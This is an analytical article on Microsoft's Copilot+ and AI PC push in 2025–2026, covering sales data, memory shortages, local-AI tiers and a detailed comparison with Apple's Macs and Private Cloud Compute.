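Most of the figures up to 2025 come from Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose*, which collects data from Microsoft and the research firms Mercury, IDC and Omdia. The British figure comes from TechTarget's *AI laptops capture 31% of retail sales this summer* (2026) and probably refers to summer 2025. Millward reports the October 2026 figure.

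| Period | Figure | What it counts | Category | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | Under 10% | Share of PC shipments | Copilot+ PC | Mercury |
| Holiday season 2024 | 15% | Share of premium PC sales | Copilot+ PC | Microsoft |
| January to March 2025 | 1.9% | Share of all PC sales (2.3% of Windows PCs) | Copilot+ PC | IDC |
| Summer 2025 | 31%, up from 18.7% | Share of notebook sales in UK shops | AI-capable notebook | TechTarget |
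| July to September 2025 | 42.5% | Share of PC shipments | AI PC | Omdia |
| All of 2026 | 55% (forecast) | Share of PC shipments | AI PC | Omdia |
| October 2026 | Over 40% | Share of laptops being built for business | Copilot+ PC | Microsoft |

None of these figures measures how many machines are in use, and together they don't form a single trend. The apparent jump from 1.9% to 42.5% within 2025 is mostly because the two figures count different categories of PC. Microsoft's 15% looks high beside IDC's 1.9% because Microsoft's figure leaves out cheaper PCs.

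*PC Market Enters Volatile Year with Confidence* (Bouchard and Ngatia, 2026) puts shipments in the first quarter of 2026 at 65.6 million, up 2.5% from a year earlier, which implies about 64 million in the first quarter of 2025. Applying IDC's figure of 1.9% for the Copilot+ share to that total gives about 1.2 million Copilot+ PCs, or about 5 million a year at that pace.

Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, said at the October event that business Copilot+ laptops amount to "tens of millions of PCs a year", in Millward's words. Even 20 million would be four times the pace of early 2025, so the growth is real. But Davuluri gave no exact number, and his figure counts laptops that manufacturers are building for business, not sales.

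Microsoft also reported more than 2 trillion local inferences (runs of a model on the PC itself) a month, for search, images, video calls and other features. Light use could produce that total, because software that blurs the background of a video call may need one inference for every frame. At 30 frames a second, that is 108,000 inferences an hour, so 2 trillion would be about 18.5 million hours of calls. Across 20 million PCs, that is less than an hour per PC each month.

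### Why sales grew

Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, and PCs still running it stopped receiving regular security updates. Many companies replaced their Windows 10 PCs. TechInsights' *Windows Refresh and Inventory Pull-in Drive Notebook PC Market to Three-Year High* (2026) attributes strong notebook shipments at the end of 2025 to these replacements and to early stocking.

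Growth continued into 2026 for similar reasons. TechInsights' *Commercial Refresh and Cost Pressures Shape Notebook PC Market in Q1 2026* (2026) reports a 5% rise in notebook shipments, to 51.4 million, as companies replaced old machines and buyers tried to avoid higher memory prices. Bouchard and Ngatia also mention new products. Some of the growth came from PCs being shipped earlier than they otherwise would have been. Gartner's *Market Share Alert* (2026) says manufacturers and distributors built up stock before memory became more expensive, which raises shipments even if nobody has bought the PCs yet.

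People bought PCs to replace old ones, and so many of the new PCs could run AI mainly because chipmakers now build NPUs into most new laptop chips. Kieren Jessop, an analyst at Omdia, told Engadget that customers go to buy a device and it "just so happens to have an NPU". Omdia expects AI PCs to make up 75% of shipments by 2029, with Windows machines accounting for 80% of those. Windows AI PCs would then be 60% of all new PCs, but this forecast depends mostly on what chipmakers plan to produce.

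Demand for AI itself is harder to identify in the data, because a company that replaces a Windows 10 laptop with an AI PC may not have chosen it for the NPU. Gartner does list upgrades to AI PCs as a reason for business purchases, and Counterpoint Research expected more programs with local AI features to help sales in 2026.

In early 2025, when buyers could still easily choose a PC without a fast NPU, Copilot+ PCs took less than 2% of the market. That is the closest thing to a test of demand for them. It was a slightly unfair test because the machines were expensive and Recall had not reached the general public, but it suggests that few people would pay extra for the AI features available then.

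### Did buyers want AI?

Dell admitted in January 2026 that AI alone was not a good enough reason for customers to buy a PC, according to TechSpot's *Nobody wanted an "AI PC," so Microsoft stopped calling it that* (2026). TechSpot concludes that the same was true across the market, and that people bought PCs with NPUs because they needed new PCs and the new ones had NPUs.

James Howell, Microsoft's vice president of Windows marketing, told Engadget in 2025 that he had never seen a new category of hardware adopted faster than Copilot+ PCs, but he would not give a figure to support this.

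US organisations' plans look more encouraging. In a survey reported in *Don't fall behind* (Mainelli, 2026), 75% expected to have deployed Copilot+ class PCs by the end of 2026, and more than half expected such PCs to make up at least half of their fleet by then. But Qualcomm, which sells chips for these PCs, paid for the survey, and the results don't show how many PCs organisations bought or why.

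Some of the survey answers are hard to believe. According to the survey, 8% of organisations had reached the halfway point in 2024 and another 21% in 2025. But Copilot+ PCs went on sale only in mid-2024, and companies usually keep PCs for several years. Some respondents may have counted any recent PC with an NPU.

Microsoft's marketing suggests the label didn't attract buyers. Foley says the company began to back away from its Copilot+ campaign in late 2024. A year later it was promoting "Hey Copilot" voice commands and other features that run in the cloud, and Engadget found that only one of the new features needed an NPU. In September 2026, representatives of Microsoft and Qualcomm confirmed the companies no longer call new devices Copilot+ PCs, although the capabilities remain.

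Microsoft still uses "Copilot+ PC" as a technical category. Davuluri used the name when giving his sales figure, less than two weeks after TechSpot reported that it was ending. Later in October, Bowden reported that Microsoft was adding features to Copilot+ PCs "after a period of stagnation". If those features are useful, they will also benefit people who bought a PC with an NPU without meaning to. Engadget credits the specification with two benefits unrelated to AI, which are making 16 gigabytes of memory standard on these PCs and pushing Microsoft to improve Windows on Arm.

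### Memory prices in 2026

AI data centres and PCs use the same supply of memory chips. As data centre operators bought more, prices rose and PC makers could not get enough. This is a problem for Microsoft's plan to run large models on PCs, because each PC would need a lot of memory.

The shortage ended the growth in PC shipments. *Global PC sales decline in Q2 2026* (Hunt, 2026) reports the first fall after nine quarters of growth, with only one Windows brand still growing. IDC measured a 3.8% decline in that quarter and a 20.1% decline in the next, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*. The second decline amounted to 15.8 million fewer PCs than a year earlier. Part of that drop is probably because shipments were unusually high in 2025, when companies were replacing PCs just before the Windows 10 deadline.

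Cheap PCs suffer most because manufacturers have little profit to absorb a price rise. *New PC purchases see sharpest drop in nearly three years* (Morales, 2026) reported a forecast of a 14% contraction that would hit budget laptops hard. IDC found that shortages of entry-level PCs sent some buyers to tablets, where memory makes up less of the cost. It expected combined shipments of PCs and tablets to fall by 10.4% in 2026, to 401.9 million.

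Bonk (2026), in *PC shipments just fell for the first time in two years*, reported in July that manufacturers' revenue was still rising despite the drop in shipments. TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026) attributes this to more expensive AI PCs. Microsoft raised the prices of all its Surface PCs, according to Windows Central's *Global PC shipments actually grew in Q1 2026*. Its Windows business, by contrast, is shrinking faster each quarter because of the memory shortage, according to Ehsan (2026) in *The Memory Crunch Is Crushing Microsoft Windows PC Sales*.

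When cheap PCs disappear from the market, AI PCs make up a larger share of sales even if people don't buy more of them. If 40 of every 100 PCs sold are AI PCs and sales of the others fall by 20, the AI PC share rises from 40% to 50%. This could be inflating Microsoft's October figure.

According to IDC, PC shipments fell from about 78.6 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 62.8 million a year later. If the share of AI PCs rose from 42.5% to Omdia's forecast of 55%, the number shipped grew by only about 3%, from 33.4 million to 34.5 million. This is only an illustration, because the 55% is a forecast for the whole year and comes from a different firm.

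High prices also push specifications down. Microsoft's latest Surface range includes models with 8 gigabytes of memory, half the Copilot+ minimum. Their owners can use cloud AI, but people who buy a less expensive PC in 2026 may be unable to run Copilot's local features until they replace it. Tom's Hardware cites experts who don't expect the shortage to ease until 2029.

### How many PCs can use each part of the plan

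Microsoft's plan includes even the 8-gigabyte machines. Windows Central's *Think your 8GB Windows PC is too weak for AI?* describes company slides, shared by a user on X, that divide PCs into four tiers:

- **Tier 0:** Windows PCs with 8 gigabytes of memory.
- **Tier 1:** Copilot+ PCs with 16 to 64 gigabytes.
- **Tier 2:** "builder" PCs for building and running models, including those with RTX Spark.
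- **The highest tier:** machines such as DGX Station that can run frontier models.

Microsoft counts more than 1.6 billion monthly active Windows devices. MXC could reach a large part of them, but it is unclear how many run a recent enough version of Windows 11.

Copilot's local features have a much smaller potential audience than Windows as a whole. A rough estimate is that 30 to 100 million Copilot+ PCs are in use, based on sales of about 1.2 million in early 2025 and tens of millions a year by late 2026. Even the upper end is only 6% of Windows devices.

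| Part of the plan | PC required | Approximate reach |
|---|---|---|
| MXC process containers | Windows 11 version 24H2 or later | Hundreds of millions, if half of Windows PCs qualify |
| New Windows Search | Windows 11 | At least as many as MXC |
| Copilot's use of local files and models | Copilot+ PC | Perhaps 30 to 100 million |
| Coding model in VS Code | Nvidia graphics chip with at least 96 GB of memory, in practice a 128 GB PC | A tiny fraction of 1% |

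Graphics chips could let more people run small local models. TechSpot's *Microsoft is now letting Nvidia GPUs run local AI features* (2026) reports that some features once reserved for Copilot+ PCs can run on Nvidia chips, which many gaming PCs have. *Microsoft is reportedly testing Copilot+ AI features with discrete GPUs* (Morales, 2026) reports that in June this required an experimental version of Windows with Developer Mode turned on. Microsoft has not promised that Copilot's new access to local files will work on the same machines.

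The coding model reaches by far the fewest PCs, since RTX Spark PCs are new and expensive. Even a million suitable machines would be 0.06% of Windows devices. Some Tier 2 PCs can't run the model in VS Code because they have AMD's Ryzen AI MAX+ 400 instead of an Nvidia chip.

Millward reports that Microsoft will offer owners of smaller RTX Spark machines a version of Nvidia's Nemotron with more than 70 billion parameters. Stored at 2 bits per parameter, it uses just over 20 gigabytes, so it should fit on a 32-gigabyte laptop and leave about 12 gigabytes for everything else. Microsoft is also preparing DeepSeek V4 Flash for these PCs, but its 284 billion parameters take up 71 gigabytes even at 2 bits each, so it too needs a 128-gigabyte machine.

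The audience for local AI will grow slowly as people replace their PCs. If manufacturers sold 40 million Copilot+ PCs a year and none went out of use, four years of sales would add 160 million, a tenth of the Windows devices in use today.

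## Microsoft's challenge to Apple

PC shipments fell by a fifth in the third quarter of 2026, but Apple's Mac revenue rose by 23.7%, according to *Apple announces record $114.5B fourth-quarter results* (Snell, 2026). Some Mac buyers wanted a computer for running AI models and agents, and Microsoft now wants to attract the same customers. Reuters described the San Francisco event as a challenge to Apple's push to bring more AI into personal devices.

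Microsoft is openly targeting the MacBook Pro. Brett Ostrum, who runs the Surface business, told The Verge that the Copilot+ PCs of 2024 competed with the MacBook Air because no chip available at the time could match a MacBook Pro, and that Nvidia's chips changed that. *Microsoft Comes to Kill the MacBook Again* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the interview.

### Why people run AI on Macs

Macs have had unified memory since the M1 chip in 2020, so a Mac with enough of it can hold models that don't fit on an ordinary graphics card. Doug Brooks, a product manager for Apple's chips, claimed that the Mac mini and Mac Studio had become the preferred machines for running AI agents, according to MacRumors' *Apple Silicon Exec Explains Mac Mini AI Demand and On-Device Future* (2026).

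Brooks was promoting his own product, but there is other evidence. Apple normally launches Macs in the autumn, but it released new versions of both desktops in August because of demand from AI users, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Apple Caught Off Guard by AI Demand* (Charlton, 2026). Delivery times had reached 12 weeks (Blake, 2026, *Apple Mac Mini and Mac Studio Face Supply Shortages*). OpenAI alone reportedly bought tens of thousands of the two machines (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Buys Thousands Of Mac Minis Triggering Shortages*).

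OpenAI reportedly wanted Macs for reinforcement learning and for agents that operate computers. Such an agent needs a computer to practise on, but its model can run in a data centre. Many personal agents can also use a model that runs elsewhere. Someone who leaves OpenClaw running at home with a cloud model needs a small, quiet computer that is always on, such as a basic Mac mini, which costs $899. Only part of the demand for Macs to run agents therefore comes from buyers who want to run large models locally.

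For these buyers, Microsoft has prepared a Windows version of OpenClaw's gateway for small desktop PCs, with MXC included from the start, according to ifanr's *Windows 迎来 AI 时代最大更新，拉来黄仁勋跟 Mac 宣战* (2026). Microsoft hopes people will use these PCs as permanent hosts for agents at home or in the office.

Apple's sales figures give little indication of how much of the growth came from AI. Apple sold a record number of Macs in the year, but Mac revenue was below its 2021 record, according to a Snell article quoted in Tsai's *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (2026). The average Mac therefore sold for less than in 2021. This suggests that the growth came more from the MacBook Neo, a cheap laptop that Siegler says is "devouring" the low end of the market, than from expensive machines for AI. The new Mac Studio can't have contributed much to the quarter's growth either, because it went on sale four days before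 the quarter ended. AppleInsider's *Why AI is driving demand for Mac mini and Mac Studio* (2026) disputes that AI explains the shortages, though it agrees that AI gives businesses reasons to buy more Macs.

### How the machines compare

The table shows the most memory each machine offers. The last column is a calculated limit, not a measured speed. It uses the earlier example of a 120-billion-parameter model that reads 2.5 gigabytes of parameters for each token.

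| Machine | Maximum memory | Memory bandwidth | Price at that memory | Limit in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra | 128 GB | About 273 GB/s (estimate) | $5,900 | 109 |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | 128 GB | About 273 GB/s (estimate) | $6,000 | 109 |
| 16-inch MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | $7,549 | 246 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s, if it matches the laptop | More than the $2,499 starting price | 246 |
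| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | About $22,300 | 480 |
| Mac mini, M6 | 32 GB, if it matches the M6 laptop | 170 GB/s, on the same assumption | More than the $899 starting price | Model doesn't fit |

The MacBook Pro's price and bandwidth, and the price of the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio without the charge for extra storage, come from *How Much Would It Cost To Max Out The New OLED MacBook* (Adorno, 2026). The M5 Ultra's bandwidth is from Apple (2026), and the Mac Studio's starting price is from *Apple introduces new Mac Studio with M5 Max and M5 Ultra* (Evans, 2026). The figures for the M6 laptop are from *MacBook Pro (M6, 2026)* (Tsai, 2026).

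With 128 gigabytes of memory, the MacBook Pro costs 28% more than the Surface and has about 2.2 times the memory bandwidth. Its price also includes twice as much storage and an anti-glare screen. Both laptops can hold the same models, but the Mac should generate text much faster. Wiggers measured 90.9 tokens a second for Qwen3-Coder 30B on the Surface. The MacBook Pro's M5 Max chip would reach about 200 if it used the same share of its bandwidth, but confirming that would require testing the same model on both machines.

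In Microsoft's own comparison, the Surface is two to six times as fast as a MacBook Pro. This result is very different because Microsoft measured the time to the first token and the speed of generating images and video, which depend mainly on computing power, a strength of Nvidia's chips. Microsoft also chose a MacBook Pro with the M5 Pro, Apple's second-best laptop chip. The M5 Max has up to twice as many graphics cores, which could eliminate most of the Surface's lead on the first token but probably not on images or video.

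Apple has been working on this weakness. Each graphics core in the M5 chips has a "Neural Accelerator" for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in processing a prompt. Apple says this makes the M5 Max in the Mac Studio up to 3.9 times as fast at AI as its predecessor. An agent that keeps opening new files may still do better on the Surface, while one that writes a lot of code from a short prompt should do better on the Mac.

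The Mac Studio is a difficult rival for the Dev Box. The M5 Ultra version starts at $5,499, $500 less than the Dev Box, and has more than four times the bandwidth, though at that price it may have less than 128 gigabytes of memory.

For the largest models, Microsoft has Windows machines built on DGX Station, with up to 748 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio would have almost nothing left for the KV cache or the operating system. Apple's solution is to connect several Mac Studios so that they share a model. Apple claims that four run AI up to three times as fast as one. Four with 512 gigabytes each would cost about $89,000.

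### The software on each side

Both companies combine a general assistant with tools for developers:

| Purpose | Apple | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Siri AI | Copilot |
| Small built-in model for apps | Apple's on-device model | Phi Silica |
| Running other models | Core AI and MLX | Windows ML, Foundry Local and llama.cpp |
| Coding | Xcode, with support for coding agents | GitHub Copilot, with a local coding model |
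| Limiting agents | macOS permissions and the Seatbelt sandbox | MXC |
| Private processing in the cloud | Private Cloud Compute | Contract terms and access controls |

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's operating systems, includes Siri AI, a rebuilt version of the voice assistant that came with macOS 27. Apple's first attempt to modernise Siri failed, but the new version "seems to be working", Siegler writes. In Apple's (2026) results statement, chief executive John Ternus listed it among the company's attractions for the holiday season. As of December, Microsoft had promised but not yet delivered access to files and settings for Copilot comparable to Siri AI's.

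App developers have been able to use the small language model built into Apple's systems since 2025. It has about 3 billion parameters, works offline and costs the developer nothing per request, so it suits summaries and short rewrites, as Phi Silica does on Windows. Core AI is a new set of tools for putting larger or custom models into Mac apps. MLX is an open-source framework for running, training and fine-tuning models, designed around Apple's unified memory.

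Apple's sales pitch is almost the same as Microsoft's. Apple says Mac Studio owners can run large models "without counting tokens or worrying about rising cloud costs". The main difference is that Microsoft also supplies a large coding model and connects it to its own coding assistant, while a Mac owner has to choose a model and set it up. A 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro has enough memory for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, but VS Code offers the model only on PCs with an Nvidia chip.

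MXC also runs on macOS, so developers can confine an agent on a Mac with Microsoft's kit, although Intune's containment policies cover only Windows.

### Where a cloud request goes

Neither company can run all of its AI on the user's machine. Siegler points out that Apple was promoting a mix of local and cloud AI well before Microsoft called it hybrid intelligence. Apple intended Private Cloud Compute for requests that a device couldn't handle, but in his view those "ended up being pretty much everything" in the early days.

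Apple published the design of Private Cloud Compute in 2024. A request goes through four steps:

1. The device decides whether it can answer by itself. If it can't, it selects the data the request needs.
2. It checks that the server is running software that Apple has made public for inspection, then encrypts the data so that only approved servers can read it.
3. Another company relays the request, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
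4. The server calculates the answer, sends it back and deletes the data. Apple's staff have no means of logging in to read it.

Copilot works more like an ordinary online service. Microsoft's servers can keep prompts and answers, and customers rely on contracts, settings and audits to limit what the company does with them. Apple's design lets researchers check much of its privacy promise themselves, though they still have to trust Apple's chips. The design doesn't stop an agent from following instructions hidden in a document.

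Deletion isn't an advantage for a bank that has to keep a record of what its employees asked an assistant and what it answered. Microsoft's approach makes keeping that record easier. Microsoft also offers models from several companies, while Apple's guarantees don't cover an outside chatbot that a user chooses to use.

Apple's software decides automatically where a request runs, whereas a developer using GitHub Copilot can require it to run on the local model.

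### What the assistant may do

Microsoft wants Copilot to work across the whole PC. ifanr reports that in the October tax demonstration, the agent also zipped the files and drafted an email to an accountant, and that it asked for permission at every step. Copilot will also be able to build a small Windows app from a single prompt.

Apple has built Siri's actions around App Intents, a system in which developers list what Siri may do in their apps. An email app, for example, can let Siri send messages. App Intents is similar to the connectors that Windows agents use, and it limits mistakes because the developer defines each action in advance. But it leaves out programs whose developers haven't taken part. Microsoft's Copilot Actions can operate such programs by clicking and typing, which is more flexible but more prone to mistakes.

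Mac users can already use Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw to read files and run commands, without waiting for Apple to allow more. macOS normally asks the user before an app opens the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder. Once the user agrees, the agent can read everything in that folder, so the risk is much the same as on Windows.

### The case for Microsoft

Nvidia is Microsoft's biggest advantage. Most AI research software is written for CUDA first, and most data-centre servers that run AI models use Nvidia chips. A developer can test a program on an RTX Spark laptop and move it to one of those servers with few changes. On a Mac, the developer may have to wait for someone to adapt a new tool to Apple's chips, or rent an Nvidia server for testing. This matters much more to people who train or modify models than to those who only want a coding agent.

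Buyers also have more choice, because five other manufacturers make RTX Spark laptops, including a Lenovo that converts into a tablet. Competition between them could lower prices, and a shortage at one company wouldn't necessarily stop sales at the others, though they all depend on Nvidia for the chip. Owners can replace the Surface Laptop Ultra's storage drive, while Adorno notes that a MacBook Pro's storage is fixed at purchase.

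GitHub gives Microsoft a direct connection to programmers, and many large companies already manage their PCs with Intune. Those companies can let employees run agents on Windows and limit what the agents do with tools they already have. That may persuade an IT department to choose Windows even if the company's programmers would rather have Macs.

### The case for Apple

Apple's laptops are still more efficient. Apple claims 24 hours of battery life, according to *Apple Brings Touch to the Mac with New OLED MacBook Pros* (Voorhees, 2026), while Microsoft claims 15 hours of video. The companies test differently, but reviewers also found a large gap. The 16-inch MacBook Pro weighs half a pound less than the Surface Laptop Ultra, despite its larger screen. *Surface Laptop Ultra review* (Hardawar, 2026) calls Microsoft's laptop the most powerful Surface yet but concludes that it still lags behind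 Apple.

Apple's redesigned MacBook Pro, which has a touchscreen, reached customers on 6 November, only three weeks after Microsoft's new Surface laptop. Li (2026) reports in *Apple posts record September quarter under new CEO* that Apple has raised prices without losing buyers. Expensive memory hurts both companies, but Apple has been accepting lower profit margins as well as charging more, Snell writes in the article that Tsai quotes.

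Siegler thinks Microsoft is trying to sell the Surface to two different groups, and doubts that many people will buy it. Those who are serious about local AI need the 128-gigabyte version, and for $100 more they can buy the Dev Box, which doesn't have to save power. Designers and video editors already have the MacBook Pro.

Many technical users also distrust AI in Windows. An open-source tool for removing Windows' AI features has more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, according to ifanr. That number is tiny compared with the number of Windows PCs, but the people who star projects on GitHub are mostly the developers Microsoft is trying to attract.

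Microsoft's best software for developers gives Mac users little reason to switch to Windows, because GitHub Copilot, VS Code and MXC all run on Macs. Mac users miss only the built-in local coding model, which costs very little to use in the cloud. Microsoft could therefore do well with developers even if they keep buying Macs.
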